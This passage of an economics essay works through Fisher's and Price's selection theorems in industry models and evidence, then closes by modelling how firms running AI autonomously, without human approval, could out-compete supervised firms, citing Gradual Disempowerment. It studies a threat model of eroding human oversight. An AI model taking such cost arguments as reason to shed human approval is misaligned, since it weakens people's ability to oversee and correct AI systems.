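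Frank stresses that the split is only algebra until an analyst gives it a causal meaning by treating the b values as real effects and deciding what to hold fixed. Fisher asked what would happen to mean fitness if gene frequencies changed and average effects did not. That is a clear causal question, and Frank cites Lee and Chow, who showed that Fisher's average effect matches the result of an ideal intervention in the modern theory of causation. Others can reasonably ask a different question. Frank sees no resolution between those who find it misleading to isolate a force from its system and those who find it helpful, and he recommends understanding both views.

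He compares selection to gravity, which physicists treat as a force in its own right even though the path of a falling body also depends on friction. The comparison makes the theorem seem somewhat more predictive than it is. A physicist can calculate the pull of gravity on a body from masses and distances without watching it fall, but the theorem does not give the next value of the additive variance, so a biologist has to measure it again whenever gene frequencies or the environment change.

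In Frank's form of the theorem, the partial change is a sum over alleles of each allele's average effect times its change in frequency. The variance gives only the total, so a figure of 0.005 could come from a gene for disease resistance or from one for clutch size. By measuring the separate terms as well, she could learn what the species was getting better at.

The chain rule is also used to train neural networks. Engineers choose a measure of a network's error and calculate how much the error would change if they adjusted each numerical parameter while holding the others fixed. They do this with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network, and then adjust all the parameters together. Frank argues that natural selection does something similar when differences in reproductive success change the frequencies of many genes at once.

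In both learning and evolution, the separate effects of the parts can be misleading if the parts interact. Suppose the error is (a + b − 10)² and both parameters start at zero, so that the error is 100. Raising either a or b to 10 would remove the error, but raising both to 10 would leave it at 100. Engineers avoid this by taking small steps and recalculating the effects after each one. Frank thinks such partial adjustments usually work well enough in both processes.

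The analogy is weaker over many steps. Engineers usually measure error the same way throughout training, so they can check whether the small gains have added up. Selection has no such fixed measure. In Grafen's model, the partial change can be positive every year while the average bird stays 2 mm behind an ideal that keeps moving.

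## When prices and costs move during selection

As with Grafen's birds, selection can act on an industry every year without changing the average. Low-cost firms gain market share and the industry's average cost falls, but if the market price falls just as fast, the firms' average profit per unit stays the same.

### A price that follows cost

Take the three firms with unit costs of £8, £10 and £12 again, with f at 0.05. At a price of £12, their combined capacity grows by 9% a year. Suppose that demand also grows by 9% a year. If the price stayed at £12, capacity would soon outrun demand, because the fastest-growing firm would make up more and more of the total. So let the price move instead, by just enough to keep capacity growing in step with demand. Writing g_D for the growth rate of demand,

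f (p − h̄) = g_D, so p = h̄ + g_D / f

The last term is £1.80, so the price is £1.80 above mean cost as long as f and g_D stay the same. Mean cost still falls at the speed f V, because the price does not affect how shares change. The price therefore falls at f V too, and the average margin does not change.

Price's split of mean fitness works here with firms in place of alleles. The industry's mean growth rate is the sum of s_i times g_i, and either factor can change:

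dḡ/dt = Σ g_i (ds_i/dt) + Σ s_i (dg_i/dt) = Var(g) + f (dp/dt)

The first sum is the partial change, which is 0.0049 a year for these firms. The second sum is the environment change. The price is falling by 9.8 pence a year, which lowers every firm's growth rate by 0.05 × 0.098 = 0.0049 each year, so the two changes cancel exactly.

| Year | Share of the £8 firm | Mean cost | Price | Growth of the £8 firm | Growth of the £10 firm | Growth of the £12 firm |
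|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | £10.20 | £12.00 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 47% | £9.25 | £11.05 | 15.2% | 5.2% | −4.8% |
| 20 | 73% | £8.58 | £10.38 | 11.9% | 1.9% | −8.1% |
| 30 | 89% | £8.23 | £10.03 | 10.2% | 0.2% | −9.8% |

The best firm's growth rate halves over thirty years because its success lowers the price that every firm can charge. It still does everything as well as before, and it always outgrows the £10 firm by ten percentage points.

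Fisher's principle therefore holds for average cost but fails for average profit. A firm's unit cost in this model doesn't depend on the price, so the mean of unit costs has no environment term. Profit and growth do depend on the price. At a fixed price, the mean rate of profit on capital would rise by just under one percentage point a year, but here the price falls enough to keep it at 18%. Buyers get the whole gain, and after thirty years they pay £1.97 less per unit.

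If a lower price makes people buy more, firms keep a little of the gain for a while. Suppose demand rises by an extra 1% for every 1% fall in price. The price at first falls by about 0.8% a year, so capacity must grow 0.8 percentage points faster, which requires a margin about 16 pence higher. That extra margin shrinks as selection reduces the variance and the price falls more slowly.

### Metcalfe's marginal firm and Steindl's rigid price

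This price rule is close to Metcalfe's own. Bloch and Metcalfe (2017), in *Innovation, Creative Destruction and Price Theory*, confirm that in his models of 1994 and 1998 the price balances demand with what firms can produce at full capacity. They add a condition that the smooth formula leaves out. In Metcalfe's perfect market, where every buyer pays the same price, the price never drops below the unit cost of a firm that is still producing. The least efficient firm just breaks even and doesn't invest, so the growth of the others drives it out of the market. The price then falls until the next least efficient firm is in the same position.

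In the three-firm industry, the £12 firm breaks even at the start. Suppose the price stays at £12 and this firm supplies whatever demand the other two leave over. At first its output holds steady, because the other two grow only as fast as demand. Then they begin to outgrow demand, and after about seven and a half years they can supply the whole market. By then the average margin has risen from £1.80 to £2.92. The price must then drop to about £10.88 to keep capacity in line with demand, which brings the margin back to £1.80. After that, the price falls with mean cost and reaches £10 in about year 31, when the £10 firm only breaks even. Buyers still get the gain from lower costs, but late and in steps, and the average margin is constant only when viewed over decades.

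Steindl, one of the neglected writers on whom Metcalfe built, assumed a different price rule. His low-cost firms are the price leaders, and at first they keep the price fixed because they are already gaining market share. The cost savings from selection become profits, which firms then invest in new capacity. If the three firms held the price at £12 and went on investing as though they could sell everything, 6% of their capacity would be idle after five years and 22% after ten. In Steindl's account, the low-cost firms eventually respond with price cuts and aggressive selling, which drive out the high-cost firms. The survivors then recognise a common interest in ending the price war and stop reinvesting all their profits. Margins rise and the industry stagnates.

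Average cost falls in both accounts, but who benefits depends on how firms set prices. Bloch and Metcalfe think that pricing rules like Steindl's matter most in markets that an innovation has just disrupted. Firms in these markets set prices by adding a margin to cost, change them rarely and often follow a leader. If they are right, buyers are least certain to benefit soon from lower costs in the industries where cost differences are widest. Bloch and Metcalfe's argument is theoretical, and they offer it as tentative hypotheses.

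### When buyers are slow to switch

Metcalfe treats the perfect market as an extreme case. In other markets, some buyers don't notice a better offer or don't bother to switch, so firms can charge different prices. A low-cost firm then uses part of its cost advantage to undercut its rivals, because it needs customers for its extra capacity.

A short calculation gives the effect on selection. Suppose a firm's sales grow faster than the market by δ for every pound by which its price is below the average price, p̄. Each firm picks the price at which its sales and its capacity grow equally fast:

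g_D + δ (p̄ − p_i) = f (p_i − h_i)

Solving this for every firm gives growth differences of

g_i − ḡ = [f δ / (f + δ)] (h̄ − h_i)

This is the earlier result with a smaller number in place of f. If δ is also 0.05, that number is 0.025 and selection runs at half speed. The three firms charge £10.90, £11.90 and £12.90 and grow by 14.5%, 9.5% and 4.5% a year. Mean cost falls by 4.9 pence a year instead of 9.8. The number approaches f and the prices converge as δ grows, which happens when buyers switch more readily. If buyers never switch, selection stops however widely costs differ.

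The average margin is still £1.80, so the average price still falls as fast as mean cost. But firms try to keep δ small. Bloch and Metcalfe observe that they put much effort into building barriers to switching through new products, marketing and customer loyalty. The speed of selection therefore depends partly on how well threatened firms keep their customers.

### When firms' own costs change

The effect of changes in firms' own costs adds to that of selection. Over a step of a year or a decade, the general formula that Price published in 1970 gives

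change in h̄ = Cov(R, h) / R̄ + Σ s′_i Δh_i

Here R is a firm's growth factor over the step, Δh_i is the change in its own cost, and s′_i is its share at the end of the step. Andersen calls the second term the innovation effect.

Price's formula weights each firm's cost change by its market share at the end of the step, which affects how much of a fall in mean cost counts as innovation. In an earlier example, a firm with a cost of £6 grew from 10% to 45% of the market in ten years, against rivals with a cost of £10, and mean cost fell by £1.40. If the firm had also cut its own cost by £1, mean cost would have fallen by £1.85, and the formula would attribute the extra 45 pence to innovation. With opening shares, only 10 pence would count as innovation. The other 35 pence is the £1 saving on the market share the firm gained. It depends on both the firm's improvement and its growth, so it cannot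 be assigned to one cause from the figures alone. Metcalfe and Ramlogan warn of such ambiguities in splitting productivity growth into innovation and selection.

Changes in firms' own costs also alter the speed of selection, because they alter the variance:

dV/dt = −f M₃ + 2 Cov(h, dh/dt)

If every firm saves the same number of pence, the covariance is zero and selection goes on as before. The variance grows if the firms that already have low costs save the most, and shrinks if high-cost firms catch up.

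Imitation is the most common way for laggards to catch up. Suppose each of the three firms closes a tenth of the gap between its cost and £8 every year. At first, imitation lowers mean cost by 22 pence a year and selection lowers it by 9.8 pence. But imitation also shrinks the variance of costs by about a fifth a year. Even with market shares held fixed, this would cut selection's contribution to 3.6 pence a year after five years. Selection can therefore weaken because high-cost firms have learned, which an economist might mistake for a failure of competition.

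### Growth that lowers cost

Growth may also lower a firm's costs. In his 1994 paper, Metcalfe distinguishes kinds of increasing returns, shows how they affect selection, and connects Fisher's principle with the idea, from Kaldor and the Dutch economist P. J. Verdoorn, that productivity rises faster where output grows faster. The distinction that matters most for the speed of selection is whether a firm's growth lowers only its own costs or those of the whole industry.

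Suppose first that it belongs to the firm, and that a firm growing by 10% in a year lowers its unit cost by ten pence. In general

dh_i/dt = −b g_i

with b equal to £1. The industry grows by 9% a year, so this adds 9 pence to the yearly fall in mean cost, and together with selection the fall is 18.8 pence. Kaldor and Verdoorn's part depends on the growth of demand and Fisher's on the variance.

Selection and increasing returns also interact. Low-cost firms grow faster, so their costs fall faster, and the cost gap between any two firms widens at a rate of b times f, here 5% a year. This widening at first raises the variance of costs by 10% a year, on top of the change from shifting market shares. The £8 firm becomes 99 times as large as the £10 firm in 26 years, compared with 55 years without increasing returns.

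Savings that the whole industry shares do not change the speed of selection, because they leave the differences between firms the same. As an industry grows, its suppliers may become more efficient or a common standard may spread, and every firm's costs then fall by the same amount. With the same b, mean cost again falls by an extra 9 pence a year.

How fast the cost gaps between firms widen also depends on whether a shrinking firm loses its savings. Under the rule above it does, as when a firm with a half-empty factory still has to pay for the whole building. Savings that come from experience are more likely to last, and when they do, the declining firms' costs don't rise again and the gaps widen more slowly.

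### How the worse firm can win

When cost depends on size, a firm can have the lower cost today only because it is bigger. With b equal to £1, a firm's unit cost falls by 69 pence every time its output doubles. Suppose a newcomer has 1% of the market and an incumbent has the other 99%. If both firms were the same size, the newcomer's method would make its unit cost £4 lower than the incumbent's. But the incumbent's larger scale lowers its unit cost by £4.60 relative to the newcomer's, leaving it with a 60 pence advantage. The incumbent therefore grows faster, the gap widens, and the newcomer disappears.

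The incumbent's cost advantage from scale equals the newcomer's £4 advantage from its method when the incumbent is e⁴, or about 55, times as large, which leaves the newcomer with 1.8% of the market. A newcomer that starts with 2% has an initial net cost advantage of 11 pence and eventually wins. It takes about 72 years to reach half the market, compared with about 19 if its net advantage were £4 at every size.

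Fisher's principle holds at every moment in both cases. Even when the newcomer loses, market share moves from the higher-cost firm to the lower-cost one, which lowers the average cost, but the industry ends up with the method that costs £4 more at full scale. This happens because selection depends only on firms' current costs, not on what a method would cost if more firms used it or one firm used it more.

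Growth can also slow a firm's cost reduction. Mazzucato's *A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability* combines the replicator equation with firms whose rate of cost reduction depends on their market share. When larger firms cut their costs more slowly, the simulations produced unstable shares and more than one possible outcome. This is very different from the case where larger firms have higher costs. A plausible reason is that a small firm that cuts its costs faster keeps gaining share for some time after overtaking the leader. By then the old leader is small enough to improve quickly again, so the lead can alternate between firms.

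### Foster's objection

Foster (2021), in *In search of a suitable heuristic for evolutionary economics*, argues that the incumbent's scale, not the quality of its products or methods, keeps newcomers out of a full market. He uses a case from the business scholar Clayton Christensen to show how newcomers get in. Small American steel mills with a new way of making steel began with low-grade products, which US Steel did not care about because cheap imports had made them unprofitable. The mills grew in that market and improved their productivity and quality until they could take customers from US Steel in better grades. In terms of the last example, they passed the 1.8% mark outside the incumbent's market.

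Foster thinks it is too simple to call this selection. He objects more generally that models of competitive selection assume a fixed market niche, a set of customers for whom a fixed set of firms compete. In his view, entrepreneurs create new niches, and while a niche is still open, firms grow mainly through creativity and cooperation. He had already claimed in 2000 that the selection model "will predict nothing" about firms entering an open niche. He added that when a niche fills up, the fear of elimination drives firms to invent, so variety keeps changing while selection acts on it. In his example, restaurants differ too much to compete directly, and what looks like competition between them is mostly a fast flow of new ideas.

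He puts the combustion engine at one end of a range and the mobile phone at the other. The engine had replaced horses in almost all uses in the United States by the 1950s, much as a selection model would predict. When mobile phones spread, landlines survived, cameras and watches were left with specialised uses, and people paid for phones by spending less on products across the economy. An economist can list the rivals and calculate their average cost in the case of horses and engines, but it's hard to say which firms belong on the list for phones.

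Some of Foster's criticism does not apply to Metcalfe's model, which can represent an open niche as fast-growing demand. If demand grew by 20% a year, the price in the three-firm industry would be £14.20 and the firms would grow by 31%, 21% and 11%. Their market shares would still change as fast as before. Foster would be right only if growth in a new market depended on something other than cost, such as who finds customers first. That may well be so, but it is a question about the size of f.

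The replicator equation holds wherever the differences between firms came from, so it does not matter that entrepreneurs invent on purpose while genes mutate at random. Foster argues instead that non-random variety means the spread of an innovation cannot simply be selection. His preferred method, fitting S-shaped growth curves to historical data and adding variables such as price, cannot settle whether it is, because selection between two types of firm with constant growth rates also produces an exact S-curve, the logistic. Foster accepts that a good fit is not enough and asks for a historical account as well.

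His point about cooperation is stronger. Suppose the £8 firm and the £10 firm merge and each factory keeps its own methods. The merged firm's average cost is about £9.43. Overall mean cost doesn't change, but the variance between firms drops from 1.96 to 1.39, so selection between firms would lower mean cost by 6.9 pence a year instead of 9.8. The cheaper factory may still expand while the other shrinks, but managers would now decide that.

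Bloch's *Evolutionary Price Theory* (2025) is strongest on variety that responds to selection. The imitation example showed how quickly laggards can erase the differences on which selection depends. Firms that innovate to escape trouble can create new differences, and prices help to bring this about. In Bloch's account, prices coordinate current production and also help entrepreneurs and their backers judge whether an innovation would be profitable. The innovations that prices encourage can then disrupt the order that prices had created. At a price of £12, anyone who could make the product for £8 would earn £4 a unit, which is a strong reason to try.

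Metcalfe stated Fisher's principle for selection in a constant environment, so cases in which the environment changes don't refute it. He also didn't think that selection explained everything. *Accounting for Evolution* (Metcalfe 2004) sets out one account for the logistic growth of a population, another for competition within it, and a third based on Price's theorem. Foster himself notes that Metcalfe found S-shaped diffusion so common that he proposed calling it a "logistic law".

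The reply defends the principle by limiting it to conditions that Holm and colleagues think industries seldom meet. Foster grants that differences in growth will always change market shares, and that the model therefore explains something even while firms and products keep changing. But he says it lacks predictive content except when few new varieties are appearing. That seems right, since the three firms' mean cost reaches £8.23 after thirty years only if nobody invents a £6 method in the meantime.

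## How strongly growth follows cost in real industries

The three-firm model assumes that each pound off a firm's unit cost adds five percentage points to its yearly growth. In a real industry, this number has to be measured. A wide spread of costs leads to fast selection only if the slope of growth on cost is steep. The slope can also be zero, or even have the wrong sign, so that higher-cost firms grow faster.

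### When the costlier firm invests more

Suppose two firms each have half the market and the price is £12. One makes the product for £8, but its owners reinvest little and its growth response is 0.02. The other makes it for £10, but its owners reinvest most of their profit and its growth response is 0.06. The first firm earns £4 a unit and grows by 8% a year, while the second earns £2 a unit and grows by 12%. The second firm therefore gains a percentage point of market share a year, and the industry's average cost rises by 2 pence a year. If the second firm's growth response were 0.04 instead, both firms would grow by 8% and average cost would stay at £9.

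The price cancelled out when every firm had the same growth response, but now it affects which firm grows faster. Each extra pound on the price adds two percentage points to the £8 firm's growth and six to the £10 firm's. At a price of £11, both firms grow by 6%, and at any lower price the £8 firm grows faster. If the price adjusts to keep capacity in line with demand, the £10 firm takes over the market when demand grows by more than 6% a year, and the £8 firm takes over when demand grows more slowly.

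Letting each firm have its own growth response, f_i, in the earlier derivation gives

dh̄/dt = (p − h̄) Cov(f, h) − Σ s_i f_i (h_i − h̄)²

The last term is the familiar −f V, with each firm's own response inside the sum. The first term, which is new, is the average margin times the covariance between growth response and cost. It is positive when the firms keenest to invest also have high costs. In the example, the first term is 3 × 0.02, or 6 pence a year, and the last is −4 pence, which together give the rise of 2 pence.

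Metcalfe studies this kind of industry in his 2010 model and concludes that selection on two traits differs fundamentally from selection on one. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that the variance of costs no longer determines even whether average cost rises or falls.

### Direct and indirect selection

To find out how much cost itself affects growth, an economist has to compare firms that are equally willing to invest. Holm and colleagues do this with a method that biologists developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Breeders had long known the problem in practice, because choosing parents for one trait often changes, by accident, other traits that tend to occur with it.

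Suppose an industry has four groups of firms and a price of £12.

| Unit cost | Growth response | Market share | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 0.02 | 40% | 8% |
| £8 | 0.06 | 10% | 24% |
| £10 | 0.02 | 10% | 4% |
| £10 | 0.06 | 40% | 12% |

Among firms with the same growth response, low-cost firms grow twice as fast as high-cost firms. But most low-cost firms in this industry are reluctant to invest, so as a group they grow by 11.2% a year, compared with 10.4% for high-cost firms. The slope of growth on cost is only −0.004, and mean cost falls by less than half a penny a year.

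The method fits growth to both traits at once. This gives each trait its partial slope, which biologists call a selection gradient. Here the gradient is −0.04 for cost, so a pound off a firm's cost adds four points to its growth. For growth response it is 3, so a firm whose response is 0.01 higher grows three points faster. The change in mean cost is then

Var(h) × (−0.04) + Cov(h, f) × 3 = 1 × (−0.04) + 0.012 × 3 = −0.004

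Direct selection on cost would lower mean cost by 4 pence a year, but indirect selection raises it by 3.6 pence, because selection also favours firms that invest heavily and those firms tend to have high costs. Taking the simple slope of −0.004 as the effect of cost on growth would underestimate that effect tenfold. The same calculation applies to more than two traits, with one direct effect on each trait and an indirect effect from every other trait.

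Indirect selection would lower mean cost further if the low-cost firms were the keen investors. Holm and colleagues sort outcomes for two traits into five cases, according to whether the traits tend to occur together and whether selection pushes them the same way. The industry in the table is what they call a gradient constraint. High cost and willingness to invest go together, but selection favours willingness to invest and works against high cost, so each trait slows the other's change.

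Holm and colleagues also simulated 100 firms with three traits. For the first trait, a middle value was best, and firms far from it in either direction grew more slowly. For the other two, more was always better. They raised the correlation between the first trait and one of the others in steps from 0.1 to 0.9, running the simulation 100 times at each step. At high correlations, the average of the first trait rose above its best value, even though firms with more of it grew more slowly than otherwise similar firms. The average of the correlated trait always rose, but at the highest correlations the size of the rise could not be used to infer how strongly selection acted on that trait.

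They give the example of an industry where firms with large administrative departments also have high labour costs. Selection for lower labour costs could then shrink the average department below its most efficient size.

The simulation shows how misleading appearances can be, but not how often they mislead in real industries. The method can also separate the effects of traits only if an economist has measured them. Company accounts list costs and profits but not how much the owners want to expand. Without that trait, the regression for the four groups again gives an estimate of −0.004.

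### Efficient firms earn more but hardly grow faster

The usual argument for selection is that low costs lead to high profits, and high profits lead to growth. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, tested whether more productive firms grow faster, either directly or because they earn more. They used records of manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They compared firms only within narrow sectors, most of which had at least 100 firms every year.

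Such records do not list unit costs, so Bottazzi and his co-authors measured efficiency by productivity, meaning value added per employee. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. The researchers measured growth by the change in sales at constant prices, and profitability by value added minus labour costs, as a share of sales. If selection worked as in the simple model, growth would rise with productivity.

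They sorted the firms in each sector into 15 groups by productivity and found that average growth was much the same in every group. A plot of growth against profitability was also flat. But profitability rose clearly with productivity, most steeply among the least productive firms. So the argument failed at its second step, from profit to growth.

The researchers then gave each firm its own constant in a regression, to allow for lasting features of the firm that the records do not show. They found that, in almost every sector, firms grew faster in years when their productivity was above their own average. The effect was small compared with the differences in growth between firms. Bottazzi and colleagues put productivity's contribution to the variance in growth at typically below 5%, but they seem to have understated it. Their formula gives a share of the total variance, but they treat the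 result as a share of only the part that the regression explains. Read as shares of the total variance, their figures average about 12% in Italy and 13% in France. Productivity explains much more of the variance in profitability, about 35% on average.

They also measured how long differences between firms last. A firm whose productivity is 10% above the average one year tends to be about 10% above it the next year too. But a firm that grows ten percentage points faster than usual one year grows only about two points faster the next. If lasting differences in efficiency caused most of the differences in growth, fast-growing firms would tend to keep growing fast.

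### Levels of productivity and changes in it

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, extended the test to 36,144 manufacturers, again with at least 20 employees, in four countries from 2000 to 2007 (from 2001 in Germany). Productivity varied widely. In the average British sector, a firm one standard deviation above the mean produced more than three times as much value per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it.

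They first split each sector's productivity growth into a part from changes inside firms and a part from shifts of employment between firms. They then estimated the share of the variance in firms' sales growth that productivity could explain. The table gives the results for the median sector in each country.

| Country | Firms | Share of productivity growth from shifts between firms | Share of variance in sales growth explained by productivity |
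|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| UK | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| US | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Shifts between firms contributed little to productivity growth in any of the four countries. Dosi and his co-authors had expected selection to be stronger in the UK and the US, where markets are less regulated, but found no sign of it. The results did not differ consistently by type of industry either. In textiles, shifts between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France but reduced it in the other three countries. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms, but still weak.

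The regressions used each firm's productivity in the current year and the year before. In the median sector, 1% higher productivity in the current year went with sales growth about 0.2 points higher, and 1% higher productivity in the year before went with sales growth about 0.2 points lower.

By these figures, a firm that permanently raised its productivity by 10% would grow about two percentage points faster that year. The next year, the two effects would cancel out and the firm would return to its old growth rate, with sales about 2% higher than otherwise. In the simple model, by contrast, a lasting cost advantage makes a firm grow faster every year. When Dosi and colleagues estimated the effects of a firm's level of productivity and its latest change separately, the level explained almost none of the variance in growth, and changes explained nearly all of the 14% to 19% in the table.

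Even the effect of changes in productivity on growth may have little to do with selection. If a firm receives 10% more orders and fills them with the same staff, its sales and its value added per worker both rise in the same year, although it has not become better than its rivals. The researchers found that past growth generally did not help to predict later productivity. This makes a delayed effect of growth on productivity unlikely, but does not rule out one within the same year.

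### Explained variance and the speed of selection

Both studies judge selection largely by the share of the variance in growth that productivity explains. Fisher's principle instead depends on the slope of growth on productivity multiplied by the variance of productivity. A simple calculation shows how much the two can differ.

French firms' growth rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points within a sector, and their log productivity had one of about 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. If growth rose by 0.02 for each unit of log productivity, a firm twice as productive as its rival would grow 1.4 points faster. Productivity would then explain only a quarter of 1% of the variance in growth, but selection would still raise average productivity by 0.02 × 0.25, or half a percent a year. Over 40 years, average productivity would rise by more than a fifth if new differences between firms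 replaced those that selection removed.

Selection can therefore matter to an economy even when a regression explains almost nothing. Measuring shifts in market share between firms is a better guide, because it captures their contribution directly. If productivity in an industry grows by 3% a year and a tenth of this comes from such shifts, as in the median French sector, selection adds 0.3 points a year. With the same spread as before, the slope must be about 0.012, so a firm twice as productive as its rival grows 0.8 points a year faster. At that rate, it would need about 550 years to go from 1% of the market to half. In the three-firm model, by contrast, the £8 firm grows ten points a year faster than the £10 firm, although its costs are only a fifth lower.

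These figures are rough because they treat the spread across firms as if it were weighted by size, but that can't explain such a large gap between model and data. Combining growth responses as strong as those in the three-firm model with spreads as wide as those in the data would also give an absurd result, with selection alone raising average productivity by nearly 13% a year.

### Cars, steel and supply chains

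Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, in *Replicator dynamics in value chains* (2019), review earlier attempts to find selection in data and describe the evidence as mixed at best. Metcalfe and Mario Calderini estimated the speed of selection in the Italian steel industry in 2000 and found no convincing sign of selection. Uwe Cantner and Jens Krüger found a weak tendency for more productive German manufacturers to gain share between 1981 and 1998. The tendency was stronger after reunification, which may have sharpened competition, but Krüger could not confirm the result in a later study.

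The clearest support comes from the German market for compact cars, which Cantner, Krüger and René Söllner studied in 2012. They measured a firm's fitness by the quality of its cars relative to their price, using four product features, and found that firms offering better value gained market share. Compact cars compete for the same buyers, whereas an official industry usually contains several markets and firms that sell in more than one of them. The measure also covers quality, which unit cost leaves out. But a low-cost firm that kept its prices high would not count as fit, and value for money is close to the reason people buy a car, so the result is better evidence about buyers than about whether low-cost firms grow faster.

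The 2019 paper suggests why selection might be easier to see in cars than in steel. Cantner and colleagues extend the model of selection to firms that depend on one another in a supply chain and run simulations, but they do not test the explanation on data from real firms. In their basic version, each firm keeps the same single supplier and single customer. Only the firms that sell to consumers compete on cost, and every supplier grows at the same rate as the chain it belongs to.

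Suppose two supply chains each have half the market. In the first, a supplier makes a part for £5 and an assembler adds £4, so the product costs £9. In the second, the supplier's cost is £4 and the assembler's is £7, so the product costs £11. With a growth response of 0.05, the first chain grows ten percentage points a year faster than the second. The average cost of the finished product falls by 5 pence a year, as Fisher's principle predicts from the variance between the chains. But the average cost of the part rises by 2.5 pence a year, because the higher-cost supplier sells to the lower-cost assembler. Cantner and colleagues call this a regressive development.

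In their main simulations, the researchers ran ten chains, each with ten stages of production, for 1,000 periods, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the best firms at each stage belonged to the same chain, selection lowered average cost by 0.0124 per period, averaged over all the stages. When chains formed at random, selection lowered it by 0.0040, about a third as much. If firms in the random chains could change partners for a gain of at least 10%, selection's contribution more than doubled, when one splits the interaction between cost changes and share changes evenly, as the researchers suggest. Requiring a gain of 50% left selection's contribution almost the same as without switching.

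The basic model partly assumes its own result, because its suppliers never compete and so cannot win customers by being cheaper. Real suppliers usually lie somewhere between that case and an open market. Economists could still test the model's prediction that selection on a firm's own costs is stronger in markets for finished goods than in markets for parts and materials. The results for cars and steel fit this prediction, but two industries are too few to establish it, and the researchers leave the test to future work.

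### What the measurements can miss

The evidence may be weak partly because official industries can combine products that don't compete. Suppose two firms in an industry make one product for £8 and £10, two others make another for £18 and £20, and each firm has a quarter of the industry's output. Demand for both products grows at the same rate, and within each market the lower-cost firm grows ten points a year faster. Cost then explains every difference in growth between rivals. But if an economist pooled the four firms, cost would explain only 4% of the variance in growth, and the slope would be about −0.002 per pound instead of −0.05, because most of the spread in costs is between the two products.

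This mistake does not change the covariance. Pooling multiplies the variance of costs by 26 and divides the slope by 26, so their product, the covariance, still gives the correct fall in mean cost of 5 pence a year. Random errors in measured costs also inflate the variance and flatten the slope without changing the product. Weak regressions therefore count less against selection than the small contribution of shifts between firms does.

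Prices cause a more serious problem. Suppose two firms each have ten workers. One makes 100 units and sells them at £10, while the other makes 80 and sells them at £12.50. Both have sales of £1,000, so they look equally productive, although the first makes a quarter more per worker. If buyers move to the cheaper product, the first firm grows faster, and the data show no productivity difference to explain it. Statisticians adjust sales for average price changes across a sector, but this does not remove price differences between firms. Bottazzi and colleagues warn of this problem and cite Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson (2008), who separated physical productivity from prices and found that more productive firms tend to charge less. Selection may therefore be stronger than the studies suggest. However, Dosi and colleagues expect the biases they discuss, such as leaving out a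 firm's age or research spending, to make the link between productivity and growth look too strong.

Restructuring also complicates the evidence, because a firm that closes its worst factory becomes smaller and more productive at the same time. This could be why Bottazzi and colleagues found that the firms whose productivity rose most tended to lose share, the opposite of what selection would predict. Their French data leave out firms that went through mergers, acquisitions and similar changes, but ordinary job cuts could also make a firm smaller and more productive.

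Neither team could measure what happens when firms open or close. Dosi and colleagues could not tell closed firms from firms with missing figures, and both studies leave out the smallest firms. Studies that Dosi and colleagues cite find that about half of new firms close within five years. If the least efficient close first, much of the selection may happen before firms are large enough to appear in the data. Some studies that have measured this turnover find that it adds little to productivity growth, and others find that it adds a good deal.

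### A wide spread with a weak slope

None of this contradicts Fisher's principle, since a slope near zero makes the predicted speed of selection near zero as well. But the evidence undermines the common short version of it, that competition changes an industry faster the more its firms differ. This is true only if the slope stays the same. If the standard deviation of costs rises by 20% while the slope halves, the variance grows by 44% but selection slows by 28%.

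A wide spread may even be a consequence of weak selection. In the three-firm model, selection removes 96% of the variance of costs within fifty years. Bottazzi and colleagues found gaps in productivity that barely narrowed from one year to the next, so either selection was hardly reducing them or innovation was creating new gaps about as fast as selection closed the old ones. If selection was weak, a policy that made it easier for efficient firms to expand could bring a large gain, because there are still large differences between firms for selection to act on. If innovation was replacing the gaps, selection may already be strong even though the spread stays wide.

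Andersen and Holm suggest that shifts between firms might understate the effect of competition. In economic data, most change usually happens inside firms, whereas in biology selection has by far the larger effect. They attribute the contrast partly to counting whole firms instead of their separate activities. A company that expands its best factory and closes its worst is selecting among its own methods, but this appears in the statistics as improvement inside one firm. They also think that selection pressure influences managers' decisions, so some of the imitation that lowers average cost may be an effect of competition.

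## What a wide cost gap from autonomous AI would do

In data on European and US manufacturers, firms differ widely in productivity, yet the more productive ones hardly outgrow the rest. AI could widen these differences much further. Under autonomous operation, AI does a firm's work and makes its decisions without a person approving each step. A firm that keeps human approval has to pay the approvers and wait for them. If AI became reliable enough, a firm that dropped approval could have much lower costs than one that kept it. The variance of unit costs would then rise, and by Fisher's principle selection against higher-cost firms would speed up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument without the mathematics in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect strict human oversight to put firms at a disadvantage, which could make them uncompetitive.

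### A hypothetical industry

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Supervised firms, which keep human approval, make a product for £90 a unit, and autonomous firms make it for £60. The growth response, f, is 0.01 per pound per year for both, so autonomous firms grow faster by 30 percentage points a year. They start with 0.1% of the market.

By the formula for two types of firm, autonomous firms start with odds of 1 to 999 and reach half the market after ln(999)/0.3 years, or about 23. Average cost falls at a rate of f V, where V is q(1 − q) × 30² and q is the autonomous firms' share. The rate is 0.9 pence a year at the start and peaks at £2.25 a year, when each type has half the market. If autonomous firms' cost were £80 instead of £60, the gap would be £10, they would take about 69 years to reach half the market, and average cost would fall by at most 25 pence a year.

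The table follows the £60 case, assuming that total demand stays constant and that the price keeps capacity in line with demand, so that the price equals average cost.

| Year | Autonomous share | Average cost | Yearly fall in average cost | Yearly growth of a supervised firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | £89.97 | 0.9p | −0.03% |
| 10 | 2% | £89.41 | 17p | −0.6% |
| 15 | 8% | £87.52 | 68p | −2.5% |
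| 20 | 29% | £81.37 | £1.84 | −8.6% |
| 23 | 50% | £75.05 | £2.25 | −15% |
| 30 | 89% | £63.29 | 88p | −27% |

Autonomous rivals have little effect on a supervised firm for the first ten years. The firm's growth rate falls short of the industry's by the autonomous firms' market share times the gap in growth rates between the two kinds of firm. This shortfall keeps rising after the midpoint, when autonomous firms hold half the market, even though the variance in cost is then falling. By year 30, average cost is falling at less than half its peak speed, but the remaining supervised firms are shrinking almost twice as fast as they were at the midpoint.

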